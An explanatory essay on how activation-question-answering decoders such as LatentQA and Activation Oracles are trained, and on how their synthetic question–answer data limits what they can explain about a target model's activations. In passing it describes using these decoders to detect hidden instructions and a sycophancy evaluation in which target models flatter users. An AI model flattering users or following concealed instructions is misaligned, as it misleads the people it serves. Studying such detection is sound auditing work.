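# How training data limits what activation-question-answering decoders can explain

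## How a decoder learns to answer questions about activations

An activation-question-answering decoder is a language model that answers plain-language questions about another language model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally. For example, a user might give it the activations a chatbot computed while reading a message and ask what role the chatbot is playing, or whether it is about to flatter the person it is talking to. Such decoders are appealing because activations can hold information that the chatbot's replies do not show, such as a hidden instruction. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) defined the task, gave it that name and released a dataset for it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a wider mixture of tasks and called the result an Activation Oracle.

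Developers make these decoders by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on new examples. Each example is a question–answer pair attached to activations, a model's internal numbers. Most pairs are synthetic, meaning that another language model wrote them or a program extracted them from existing text. Pan and colleagues concede that there is no ground truth for what activations mean. The decoder therefore learns from whatever the pairs contain, and it can pick up their gaps and biases.

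### Tokens, layers and activations

The model under study is the target model. Like any language model it reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the list at one token can take in something from the tokens before it. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then reworks the list at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the running total, so that, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the list after layer ℓ is roughly

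$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

This list, at one token and one layer, is an activation. In the models that Pan and colleagues studied, a typical input to the decoder covers about 50 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, or about 200,000 numbers in total. A person can learn very little by looking at them directly, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The older tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property chosen in advance, such as whether a sentence is positive. With a decoder, a person can instead ask a question in words.

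Suppose someone instructs the target model "Imagine you are a pirate" and a user then asks "What colour is the sky?" The instruction is the control prompt and the user's message is the stimulus. Nothing in the stimulus mentions pirates. But attention can carry something of the instruction forward, so the activation at the word "sky" may differ from what it would have been without the pirate. (The example comes from Pan and colleagues. The details added to it below are invented.)

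### An activation in place of a word

A language model's layers operate on lists of numbers rather than words, so an activation from one model, the target, can be fed to another, the decoder. One writes a prompt that contains a dummy token, runs the decoder on it, and replaces the list at the dummy token's position with the activation. The rest of the prompt stays ordinary text. The decoder then processes the activation as if it stood for a word. The two lists are the same length because the decoder usually starts as a copy of the target model.

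Two earlier methods, *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024), required no training. They put an activation into a prompt and had the unaltered model describe it, for instance by asking it to repeat "the previous message". Pan and colleagues found such methods brittle because an activation from the middle of a model does not look like the embeddings that the model's first layers normally receive. They therefore trained the decoder to adapt to the difference.

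### One training step

In the LatentQA version, a single step goes as follows.

1. Run the target model on the control prompt and the stimulus, and save the activations from one layer. Pan and colleagues use layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, near the middle of the stack.
2. In some examples, discard the activations of the control prompt and keep only those of the stimulus. Otherwise the decoder could take a shortcut and read the words of the instruction off the instruction's own tokens.
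3. Build a prompt for the decoder out of dummy tokens, one for each saved activation, followed by a question such as "How will the assistant speak?" Run the decoder and put the saved activations at the dummy positions.
4. Work out how probable the decoder makes the labelled answer, "Like a pirate".
5. Adjust the decoder's weights a little so that this answer becomes more probable. The target model's weights stay as they are.

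In practice, training adjusts only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones. Karvonen and colleagues temporarily switch this adapter off to generate the activations, so the same network serves as both target model and decoder.

Their prompt begins with the number of the layer ("Layer 18:"), continues with one question mark per activation as the placeholder, and ends with the question. They also insert the activation differently. Replacing the placeholder's list outright made the lists at those positions swell during training, by a factor of 20 at the first layer and 100,000 at the second. So they add the activation **v** to the list **h** that is already there, after scaling it to the same length:

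$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The formula keeps only the direction of **v**. An Activation Oracle therefore has no access to anything the target model encodes purely in an activation's magnitude, however good the oracle's training data is.

### What the loss fixes

Over a whole training set of *N* pairs, the procedure minimises a single quantity, the cross-entropy loss:

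$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(a_i \mid h_i, q_i)$$

Here θ stands for the decoder's weights, *h* for the activations, *q* for the question and *a* for the labelled answer. If the answer has several tokens, the logarithm is the sum of each token's log-probability given the tokens before it. If the decoder gives "Like a pirate" a probability of 0.02, the pair contributes 3.9 to the average (in natural logarithms); at 0.5 it contributes 0.7. The formula scores the decoder only against the label, and no term depends on whether the label is true of the target model.

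What would the best possible decoder do under this loss? Assume that the pairs come from some fixed distribution *P* and that the decoder is flexible enough to express any distribution over answers. Grouping the pairs by activation and question, the expected loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(h,q)\sim P}\Big[\,H\big(P(\cdot \mid h,q)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid h,q)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid h,q)\big)\Big]$$

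The entropy *H* measures how much the labelled answers vary when the activation and question stay the same, and the decoder cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the decoder's distribution of answers is from the labelled one. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. So on inputs like the training pairs, the best decoder gives each answer exactly as often as the training data do.

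When the activation carries no information about the answer to a question, the loss is lowest if the decoder gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the training data for that question. Suppose the pairs include "What does the assistant like to drink?", the answer is "Rum" in 70% of cases and "Tea" in the rest, and nothing in the activations separates these cases. If the decoder gives "Rum" a probability of *x* and "Tea" the remainder, its average loss is −0.7 log *x* − 0.3 log(1 − *x*), which is lowest at *x* = 0.7. In general, *P*(*a* | *h*, *q*) reduces to *P*(*a* | *q*) for such questions.

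More often the activation carries part of what the question needs. If it reveals that the persona is a pirate but not what the pirate drinks, the best decoder gives the most common drink for pirates in the training data. This error is awkward because the answer is specific and suits the persona but has nothing to do with this particular pirate. The decoder's general knowledge also leads it to supply details that are missing from the activation. Chen and colleagues noted this possibility even for SelfIE, which involves no decoder training. In a description such as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", only "Mount Everest" might come from the activation, and the rest from the model's habit of continuing a sentence. They scored each word by how much its probability rose when the activation was present.

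The written answer does not show these probabilities. Pan and colleagues take their decoder's most probable token at each step, so a 70% preference for rum becomes "rum" every time. Activation Oracles were not trained to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles frequently answer even when their confidence is low. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating confidence. A confidence figure written by the oracle gave no useful signal on any oracle they tried, while scoring each candidate answer directly best separated right answers from wrong ones. This is roughly what we would expect from the derivation, because the loss shapes the probabilities but training included no labels for statements about confidence.

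In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) think that real training pairs often leave the decoder having to guess. They judge that the answers in the LatentQA dataset are often hard to retrieve from the activations, and that training on them may directly reward guessing. This is their diagnosis, and they did not count the cases.

Some inputs are unlike anything in the training set, because the question is of a new kind or the activation comes from an unfamiliar source. These inputs have zero weight in the expected loss, so the loss does not distinguish between two decoders that match on every training pair but disagree completely on these inputs. A decoder's answers to them depend on how it extrapolates.

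*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs grow less like the training inputs, a network's predictions often move towards the "optimal constant solution", the single prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network could not see its input. Under cross-entropy, this is the overall frequency of the training labels. The paper attributes the pattern to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's constant terms dominate. The pattern held across eight datasets, with exceptions such as adversarial inputs, but only one dataset was text and none of the networks wrote free-form answers. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) studies a closer case. It reports that language models' wrong answers to unfamiliar queries tend to mirror the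 responses attached to unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data, and that changing those responses changes the errors.

Neither paper tested decoders, but if decoders behave the same way, they would give the usual answer when the activation is uninformative or the input is strange. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that their decoders handled several tasks far from anything in training, so a gap in the training data makes failure possible but not certain.

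The derivation is idealised, because activations are long lists of real numbers and hardly any of them occurs twice in a finite dataset. A flexible enough decoder could lower the loss by memorising which answer goes with which list. Barez and colleagues warn that with too little data, or data that is too similar, a decoder may learn superficial correspondences between activations and explanations instead of learning to extract information.

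### Four reasons for a wrong answer

In this example, the control prompt now reads "You are a pirate and your ship is the Marigold", and the user writes "My teacher asked us what colour the sky is." The decoder receives only the activations from the user's message.

Someone asks the decoder what the ship is called, and it answers "the Sea Wolf". The target model doesn't need the ship's name to talk about the sky, so it may not have carried the name forward to these tokens. If so, the name is absent from the activation, and the decoder fills in a typical name for a pirate ship. Training on more pairs of the same sort will not fix this. Pairs whose labelled answer is "the activation does not show this" might teach the decoder to abstain, but it is hard to establish that information is absent. Barez and colleagues point out that when a probe fails to find a property, the probe may simply have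 been too weak.

When asked how old the user is, the decoder answers "a seasoned sailor of about fifty", even though the user's message suggests a schoolchild. Suppose that a probe on the same activations reliably identifies child users. The activations then contain the information, but every training question was about the assistant, so training never required the decoder to read that part of the activation. Adding training questions about the user could help in this case.

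The next error is harder to notice because held-out pairs from the same source would count it as correct. Asked "How will the assistant speak?", the decoder replies "With jolly swagger", but the target model answers the user with a curt "Blue." Suppose that the language model that wrote the training answers saw the control prompts but not the activations, and described every pirate as jolly. The decoder has then learned biased labels perfectly, and only a comparison with what the target model does would expose the error. Pan and colleagues encountered the underlying problem when they built their dataset. Given a bare "Imagine you are…", the target model did not always follow the instruction, so a label describing the instruction would sometimes have misdescribed the model.

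Finally, a decoder can fail because the form of the question or answer is unfamiliar. Asked "Pirate, butler or robot? One word only", it might produce a sentence about the assistant's friendly tone, although it gets the same fact right when the question looks like those in training. Karvonen and colleagues saw a mild case in a test on hidden instructions, where grading required a phrase of three to five words. Their oracle often replied in conversational sentences, which they traced to the conversational answers in its training data. They had GPT-4.1 extract the phrase before grading; a stricter grader would have marked correct content as wrong.

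These errors can look identical, and a single answer can have more than one cause. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on the Qwen model often answered "No" to yes/no questions regardless of what was asked. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle scored 50%, which is chance level. But when they ranked cases by the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of using the oracle's answers, a randomly chosen sycophantic case ranked above a randomly chosen honest one 83% of the time. The oracle was therefore extracting some usable information from the activations. Bauer and colleagues attribute the failure to calibration, meaning a misplaced threshold between the two answers. The scores alone don't show whether that threshold came from slanted labels or from a kind of question absent from the oracle's training.

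## How the question–answer pairs are made

The LatentQA dataset consists of invented conversations in which an assistant has an instruction to follow, and questions about how that assistant will behave. Pan and colleagues had o1-preview, an OpenAI language model from 2024, write nearly all of it. Karvonen and colleagues reused the dataset for Activation Oracles, where it makes up about 6% of the training items. The other items are yes/no questions about labelled sentences, and passages of ordinary text for which the decoder has to produce the words that came before or after.

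### Writing the LatentQA conversations

A LatentQA decoder learns to predict qualities of the target model's reply, such as its tone or purpose, from the activations of the prompt. The model answers most prompts, such as a question about the colour of the sky, in its default style, which leaves little for a label to describe. Pan and colleagues therefore put a control prompt before each message to give the reply a distinctive quality.

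Their control prompts fall into three categories. Goals tell the model to do something, such as make a pun or promote humour in difficult situations. Personas give it a character, such as a survivalist. Extractive prompts supply information, such as a story about space or a fact about the 1996 Olympics. Of the 16,732 items, 8,703 (52%) are extractive, 4,670 (28%) are goals and 3,359 (20%) are personas. Karvonen and colleagues describe the dataset as conversations in which the assistant takes on personality traits or works under constraints, which fits the goals and personas but not the extractive items.

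Pan and colleagues wrote the first controls in each category by hand. They then gave o1-preview the category and a list of examples, and asked for five new controls at a time. The exact prompts are in their code, and the paper paraphrases the ones for goals, which can be adapted to the other categories. Much of the wording is meant to prevent repetition. They told o1-preview to avoid goals that another copy of GPT-4 or Claude might come up with, and to avoid nostalgia, calmness and joy, which it often chose for emotions. They also asked for some dark goals and some neutral or positive ones, without overusing the words "fleeting" and "hint". After collecting several thousand controls, they removed those that were identical or close in meaning.

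Next, o1-preview expanded each one-line goal into a four-turn conversation. The user states the goal as an instruction, and the assistant agrees enthusiastically and explains its strategy. The user then sends an ordinary message (the stimulus), and the assistant's reply (the completion) carries out the goal. Karvonen and colleagues call the reused data system-prompt question answering, although the instruction is in a user message.

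The stimulus has to give the assistant an opening without revealing the goal, because a decoder could otherwise guess the goal from the user's message. The prompt to o1-preview includes corrected examples of this mistake. For the goal of asking a question that creates a paradox, the rejected stimulus has the user mention a fascination with brain teasers, and the accepted one is "Do you have any interesting thoughts you'd like to share?" Other corrections address the assistant's completions, one of which is far too long and another of which talks about awe instead of evoking it. Hints in the stimulus are hard to avoid entirely. For the goal of getting the user to reflect on a romantic experience, the accepted stimulus has the user feeling nostalgic, which partly suggests the goal.

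Last, o1-preview wrote the questions and answers, in two styles. Description questions are general, such as "Explain what the assistant is trying to do." Reasoning questions are about what the instruction would imply in some other situation. For the example goal of expressing despair only through paradoxes, the description answer is that the assistant "aims to evoke a sense of despair through paradoxical expressions". A reasoning question for the same goal is how the model should respond if someone asks about hope or optimism, and the answer is that it should reply with paradoxes that imply despair. Questions in both styles must not mention the goal, and a reader should not be able to work out the answer from the question alone.

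o1-preview inferred the answer to the question about hope from the conversation it had written, and nobody asked the target model. Many of these questions use the word "should", which is consistent with answers produced this way. Barez and colleagues say that a proprietary language model generated both the control prompts and the question–answer pairs, which is accurate except for the handwritten seeds.

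The prompts specify five description pairs and five reasoning pairs per conversation, so 16,732 is probably the number of conversations. Karvonen and colleagues drew 64,000 training items from the dataset, which would require repeats if each conversation had only one question and one set of activations.

For evaluation, Pan and colleagues ran a similar procedure and dropped any control that also appeared in the training set. This left 500 controls, split about evenly among the three categories. The held-out questions therefore cover new goals and personas but have the same form as the training questions.

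### One conversation, three inputs

Each conversation can supply activations from different stretches of text. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation that opens with the instruction "In your next reply, please try to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris." The user then admits hesitating to set ambitious goals and asks for thoughts. The assistant replies that the user should aim high, and boasts that it surpassed its last goal "without breaking a sweat".

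| Data type | Activations given to the decoder | Question | Labelled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The instruction | "In what way does the assistant craft its responses to the user?" | With a brief sense of self-assured victory |
| Stimulus | The user's message about ambitious goals | "How will the model express itself when asked about past difficulties?" | It should recount them "with a flair of superiority and ease" |
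| Stimulus plus completion | The user's message and the boastful reply | "If the conversation is about realistic expectations, how should the model contribute?" | By suggesting that others may need them, while extraordinary outcomes are its own norm |

With control data, the decoder learns to describe an instruction from the activations of the words that state it. With stimulus data, it gets only the activations of the user's message, which contains no boasting. Adding the completion makes the task easier again because the text now includes the boast, so a decoder could answer well by detecting the boastful tone, without any information about the instruction.

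Decoders trained on a naively built dataset often failed to generalise, and Pan and colleagues list this mixture of data types among three decisions that mattered for generalisation. They wanted the decoder to handle activations from a prompt alone as well as from a prompt with its reply, and they say the three data types cover every LatentQA task in their paper. The user's message in this example fits the instruction fairly well, because ambition is a natural subject for hubris.

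### Why the decoder does not see the instruction

For stimulus and stimulus-plus-completion data, Pan and colleagues discard the activations of the control prompt, a step they call activation masking. This prevents the decoder from answering by reading the instruction's own tokens. Those tokens may be recoverable because each token's embedding stays in the running total through later layers, although later terms may partly cancel it. Without masking, a decoder could learn to recover the word "hubris" from the activations at its position in the instruction and base its answer on that word. It would reach a low training loss while learning very little about how the instruction affects the rest of the conversation.

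At the positions of the user's message, the word "hubris" contributes no embedding. It can still have an effect through attention. In simplified form (a single attention head, with scaling steps left out), attention in layer *j* adds the following at position *t*:

$$\text{Attn}_j(t) = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_j(t,s)\, W_j\, h_{j-1}(s)$$

The weights α add up to 1 and determine how much position *t* draws on each position up to and including itself. *W* is a learned matrix, and *h* is the activation from the previous layer. Because the control prompt comes first, the sum at every token of the user's message includes the instruction's tokens. Masking happens after the target model has computed these activations. It removes the instruction's positions from the decoder's input, but whatever information attention copied from them remains in the other activations.

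The instruction must come before the user's message. If it came after, the message's activations would contain nothing about it, since the sum stops at *t*. Even in the right order, the formula shows only that information about the instruction can reach those activations. How much reaches them depends on the weights, which the target model learned for predicting text.

To choose the layers, Pan and colleagues trained a decoder for each combination of five layers to read from (0, 7, 15, 22 and 30) and five layers to write to in the decoder. Reading from layer 15 and writing to layer 0 gave the best score on the held-out pairs, 1.013, where lower is better. Writing to layer 7 instead was almost as good, at 1.017, and the worst combination, reading from layer 0 and writing to layer 30, scored 1.564. They attribute this to middle layers holding the richest representations of meaning, and to early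 writing giving the decoder the most layers to process what it receives. The comparison used LatentQA's own evaluation set, which asks about goals, personas and supplied information, so a different layer might work better for other questions.

### Making the reply match the label

Target models can ignore the control prompt, which makes the label false. Pan and colleagues used two remedies. They wrote a more insistent prompt to make the model base its answers on the instructions and put as much of the persona as possible into every response. They also had a more capable model, o1, write the conversation, including the reply. They consider the second remedy more robust and explain that o1 followed the controls better than the target model.

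When o1-preview writes the reply, the text fits the label. In the hubris example, the target model's activations then come from reading a boast that another model wrote and that the target model might never have produced. For stimulus data the change helps even less, because the decoder receives activations from before the reply, which a better-written reply cannot alter. The label is true of the target model only if that model was disposed to boast at that point. The longer prompt does address this case, because it changes what the target model reads before the reply.

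Bauer and colleagues object to this distance from the target model's own output, among other faults. In their replacement dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The decoder must answer that question from the activations of the first part.

The question–answer pairs from the original method do not depend on the target model, so they can be reused. Pan and colleagues trained decoders on the same dataset for Llama 3 models and for Gemma-3-4b-it, and Karvonen and colleagues used it for other models. Each new target model processes the same conversations and produces its own activations, but the answers stay as o1-preview wrote them. So if one model follows the hubris instruction and another ignores it, both decoders learn to answer that the assistant will boast.

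### The Activation Oracle mixture

Karvonen and colleagues assembled about a million training items, or some 65 million tokens, from three sources.

| Component | Items | Share | Text the target model reads | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt question set | 64,000 | 6.4% | LatentQA conversations | o1-preview |
| Classification | 336,000 | 33.6% | Sentences and short texts from seven datasets | Dataset labels, turned into "Yes" or "No" |
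| Context prediction | 600,000 | 60% | Web pages and chat logs | The neighbouring text |

They did not tune these proportions much and reported results for their initial choice. They also tried labels from sparse-autoencoder features but left them out of the final mixture.

In all three components, a third of the items use activations from 25% of the way through the target model, a third from 50%, and a third from 75%. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, these are layers 9, 18 and 27. Because the layer varies, each prompt starts with the layer number, which a LatentQA decoder trained on a single layer does not need. The activations always come from the target model before any fine-tuning.

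Like LatentQA, the system-prompt items use activations from the control prompt, the stimulus, or the stimulus and completion. In half of them, the decoder receives the activations of every token in the chosen stretch, as in the original format. In the other half, it receives the activations of one to three neighbouring tokens, ending between one and ten tokens before the end of the sequence. Karvonen and colleagues added these short windows so that the oracle would accept inputs of different sizes. The labelled answers are the same in both formats, so an answer that the decoder might work out from 50 activations of the hubris conversation is also the target when it receives only one, which may not contain enough information to support that answer.

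Anthropic, the AI company where several of the paper's authors work, notes in its account of the method that the model writing these answers could see the system prompt, including the full instruction. The decoder often answers without access to that instruction.

### Yes/no questions from existing datasets

For the classification items, Karvonen and colleagues converted seven published datasets into yes/no questions, with 48,000 items from each:

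- Geometry of Truth contains true and false statements.
- Relations contains facts that link two things, such as a country and its currency.
- SST-2 contains film reviews with positive or negative labels.
- MD Gender labels the gender of the person a text is about.
- SNLI pairs sentences and labels whether the second is consistent with the first.
- An NER (named entity recognition) dataset marks the people, places and organisations that a text mentions.
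- A tense dataset labels sentences as past, present or future.

The labels in these datasets predate decoders and describe the text. Nobody checked whether the target model computed the labeled property when processing that text. For example, "past tense" is a correct label for "They played soccer yesterday" whether or not the model computed the sentence's tense.

That sentence is one of the published examples, and it shows how the "No" items arise. The tense dataset gives only the correct label, here "past". For a random half of the sentences, Karvonen and colleagues replace it with an incorrect label, chosen at random if there are several, before putting the label into a question. With the correct label, the question is whether the statement is in the past tense, and the answer is "Yes"; with the substituted label, it becomes "Is this statement in the present tense?" and the answer is "No".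 The target model processes the same sentence and produces the same activations in both cases, so the decoder has to compare them with the question. A decoder that did not use the activations would be right about half the time, because each task has roughly equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers.

Geometry of Truth and SNLI already contain true and false examples, so they need no substitution. In one SNLI item, the target model reads "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country." The decoder receives activations from that sentence, along with a question that gives a second sentence as text, "The man is sleeping," and asks whether it is logically consistent with the first. The labelled answer is "No". The decoder has to do part of the reasoning here because the target model never reads the second sentence.

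Karvonen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 20 paraphrases of each task's question template to vary the questions. For example, there are many ways to ask "Is this a negative review?", and the program fills the label into one of them. With 48,000 items per dataset, each wording occurs about 2,400 times on average. That is much more repetition than in LatentQA, where o1-preview wrote new questions for every conversation.

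The paper's list of examples includes seven tasks that Karvonen and colleagues kept for testing: topic classification, language identification, singular and plural subjects, three tasks about headlines and one about the gender of historical figures. A training set rebuilt from this list would need to exclude them.

Two-thirds of the items use a single activation from a random position one to five tokens before the end of the text. The remaining third use a run of 1 to 50 neighbouring activations that ends in the same region. Varying the position matters because oracles that always received activations from the same position, such as the last token before the end-of-text marker, generalised poorly to other positions.

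When a decoder has the activations of a whole sentence, it can often solve a classification task by text recovery, which means reconstructing the words and then judging them as a reader would. Single activations get the larger share because they make this harder, though a short sentence may still be largely recoverable from its last few positions.

### Predicting the surrounding text

The largest component needs no labels. A program picks a stretch of text, runs the target model on it, and keeps some activations. The decoder must produce the tokens just before or just after. Half of the text comes from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

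An invented example is the sentence "The ferry to the island leaves at noon", with each word treated as one token. If the program keeps the activation at "leaves", the correct answer is "to the island" for a question about the previous three tokens and "at noon" for a question about the next two. The answer never includes "leaves", because Karvonen and colleagues keep the input tokens and the predicted tokens separate. Otherwise the decoder could answer correctly by naming the tokens whose activations it had received.

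By the time the target model reaches "leaves", attention may have brought in information about the earlier words, so the decoder can look for traces of them. The target model has not yet processed "at noon", though. Its activation may encode a prediction that a time will follow, and the decoder can draw on its own information about ferries, but the correct answer is whatever the web page says next. If the target model predicted "at dawn", a decoder that reported this accurately would score worse than one that answered "at noon".

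Half of the items require predicting earlier tokens, and half require predicting later ones. Half use a single activation, and half use a run of neighbouring activations. The paper is inconsistent about the lengths. Its main text gives a range of 1 to 20 for both the number of activations and the number of tokens to predict, while the appendix gives 1 to 50 for both the runs of activations and the predicted tokens. Lengths are sampled uniformly in either case, so the average answer is either 10.5 or 25.5 tokens long. An exact replication would require checking the released code.

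Under either range, context prediction makes up a larger share of the training than of the items, because the loss has a term for every token of an answer. The 600,000 context-prediction answers total about 6 million or 15 million tokens, depending on the range, while the 336,000 classification answers are one word each and total roughly a third of a million. Most of an Activation Oracle's training in writing at length therefore consists of continuing or reconstructing other people's text. Its training in describing an assistant's behaviour comes from the 64,000 system-prompt items.

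Accounts also differ on which text this component used. Bauer and colleagues, including Karvonen, say the original version used only web text. The Activation Oracles paper reports an equal mix of web text and conversations in both its main text and its appendix, and the appendix names the two collections.

Context prediction is attractive because it can use any corpus, whereas someone has to write or label the items in the other two components. Anthropic compares its role to that of pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of unlabelled text before it learns to follow instructions. The comparison also fits the mixture, in which context prediction exposes the decoder to activations from very varied text and the smaller components train it to answer questions.

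Karvonen and colleagues used this recipe for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The version for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 uses activations from a single middle layer, and its context-prediction items require predicting only earlier tokens. Its single-activation classification items always use the last token of the text, the fixed position that the other recipe avoids. Its longer classification inputs contain two to five activations. Its training adjusts all of the decoder's weights instead of a small adapter. A gap in accuracy between Claude Haiku 3.5 and the open models could therefore come from the training items, the training method or the target model.

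## What the pairs leave out and how they are slanted

Bauer and colleagues advise anyone who trains a decoder to read the training data themselves. They found that language models are not very good at writing questions about activations or at telling good answers from bad ones, so an automatic check can miss faults that a person would notice.

The training pairs show what a decoder was taught, but it may also be able to do things it wasn't taught. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model, and the oracles also did well on classification at 33% and 66%. They did much worse at 0% and 10%. Training did not include those depths, and early layers probably hold less of the relevant information; Karvonen and colleagues suspect that both contributed. So when decoders make a mistake that resembles a slant in their training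 data, the idea that the slant caused it is a hypothesis until someone changes the data and retrains.

### What the pairs cover

The LatentQA and Activation Oracle training sets contain four main kinds of question.

| Property asked about | Question form | Answer form | Source of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's goal or persona, or information it was given (LatentQA description questions) | Open and general, such as "Please describe the assistant." | About one sentence | An instruction, a user's message, or a message with its reply, nearly all from o1 models |
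| What the instruction implies in another situation (LatentQA reasoning questions) | Hypothetical, such as "How should the model approach a discussion about career aspirations?" | One sentence, often about what the model "should" do | The same conversations |
| Truth, factual relations, sentiment, gender, consistency of two sentences, named entities, tense | Yes/no, with about 20 wordings per task | "Yes" or "No" | One activation, or a run of up to 50, near the end of a short text |
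| The words before or after a passage | A request for a given number of tokens | The exact text | One activation or a run of them, from web pages and chat logs |

The last two rows make up about 94% of the Activation Oracle items, and both are about the text the target model reads. Goals and personas make up 48% of LatentQA. If the 64,000 LatentQA items in the mixture keep that proportion, only about 3% of the million items are about how an assistant tends to behave.

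Pan and colleagues say that their data "may lack diversity" because they collected only three types of control, and that other types might have helped. Karvonen and colleagues used a larger mixture but still describe it as relatively small and limited in scope. They would like more varied question types, multi-turn exchanges with the oracle, and text generated by the target model.

The answers also come in few forms. Neither dataset's description mentions multiple-choice questions or rating scales. Skill in one form may not carry over to another. Karvonen and colleagues found that, with Claude Haiku 3.5, changing the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) sometimes moved scores on yes/no questions and open questions in opposite directions.

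### What is missing

The following gaps are in the published instructions and examples. The full set of 16,732 LatentQA conversations might contain exceptions, especially among the extractive items, because Pan and colleagues print only the generation prompts for goals.

None of the four kinds of question covers the intermediate steps in the target model's own reasoning. For example, if the model is multiplying 17 by 23 and has worked out that 17 times 20 is 340, someone might ask the decoder which number the model has reached or what it will do next. LatentQA's "reasoning questions" require the decoder to reason about what an instruction implies, not about how the target model is reasoning. Context prediction comes closer, because web pages and chat logs can include worked solutions, and the decoder may have to supply the next line of one. But someone else wrote that line, and the target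 model might have solved the problem differently. Bauer and colleagues similarly say that LatentQA's questions are about specifics of a prompt rather than the model's internal reasoning.

The pairs also leave out the target model's uncertainty. "Is this statement true?" is a question about the statement, and the answer may be "Yes" whether the model is sure of it or nearly undecided. Karvonen and colleagues did try a question about confidence. Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* in fourteen details, three of them wrong. They then gave the oracle activations from individual tokens of the description and asked, "Are you confident that the statement in this text is accurate?" The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were errors. Picking three of the fourteen details at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions worked about equally well,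 and Karvonen and colleagues call the experiment anecdotal. Still, it suggests that an oracle can sometimes give useful answers to a kind of question it wasn't trained on.

The pairs also contain little information about causes. In a LatentQA conversation the assistant behaves unusually because someone told it to, so the decoder never has to distinguish between causes such as an instruction, a habit from training and a wish to please the user. To steer a target model that had been instructed to avoid stereotypes, Pan and colleagues asked their decoder a fixed list of fifteen questions about the assistant's persona and manner. One was "What factors influence the type of persona the assistant adopts?" The decoder answered that the assistant's "commitment to avoiding stereotypes and biases" influences it to adopt an unbiased persona. This restates the behaviour as its own cause and leaves out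 the instruction. A single answer proves little, but one would expect this kind of answer from a decoder trained only on descriptions.

The pairs also don't cover conflicts between instructions. Each conversation in the published format has one instruction, which the assistant readily accepts. In ordinary use, a company's system prompt may forbid what a user requests, and an auditor may want to know which one the model is about to obey. Pan and colleagues suggest, as a future application, that a decoder trained on data with ranked instructions could judge whether a target model is following its user.

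Their paper opens with another question that the examples do not cover: "What biases does the LLM have of the user?" The printed LatentQA questions are all about the assistant. The classification items include the gender of a person described in a text, but that is a fact about the text, which may be different from what a model assumes about its user.

### Labels that follow the instruction

For description questions, Pan and colleagues tell o1-preview to ask "how the model should behave, given that you know the goal". According to the opening of the printed prompt, o1-preview will receive the whole conversation, but the template at the end has room only for the user's instruction and the assistant's agreement. The printed prompts are paraphrases, so the code may differ. If it uses the same template, o1-preview wrote these answers without seeing the ordinary message or the reply, so the labels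 cannot depend on what the assistant went on to do.

The template for reasoning questions does include the message and the reply. But o1 wrote that reply to fit the goal, so the reply would rarely lead o1-preview to change the label.

A decoder trained on such labels may report instructions that no longer affect the target model. In a long conversation, for instance, a model might start out talking like a pirate and gradually return to its normal style, while traces of the pirate instruction remain in its activations. The decoder would have learned to describe a pirate from those traces. It is an open question whether decoders do this, and testing it would require conversations in which the target model ignores or forgets its instructions.

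A related risk, described by Karvonen and colleagues in their summary for Anthropic, is that an oracle's explanations may reflect its own understanding more than the target model's. For example, a target model may represent several clues about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. A decoder trained to predict demographics could combine the clues and answer "Irish", which might be true of the user but not something the target model had inferred. Training that scores answers against facts about the user or a text rewards the decoder for making this inference.

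The o1-written replies always carry out the instruction, but a real target model sometimes refuses, misunderstands or only partly follows an instruction. The pairs give the decoder little or no training on activations from such cases.

People who use decoders often want to know what a model is computing as it writes its own text, and Bauer and colleagues give this as a reason for training on such text. In LatentQA, however, the target model reads replies written by o1, and it did not write the web pages and chat logs used for context prediction either. Activations plausibly differ between reading and writing in ways that matter to a decoder, but we cannot tell how much from the datasets alone.

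### The generator's habits

Pan and colleagues warned o1-preview about nostalgia, calmness and joy, and about the words "fleeting" and "hint". People rarely write such warnings without a reason, so these are fairly good evidence of what the model produced without them. They don't show how much of that material remains in the final dataset.

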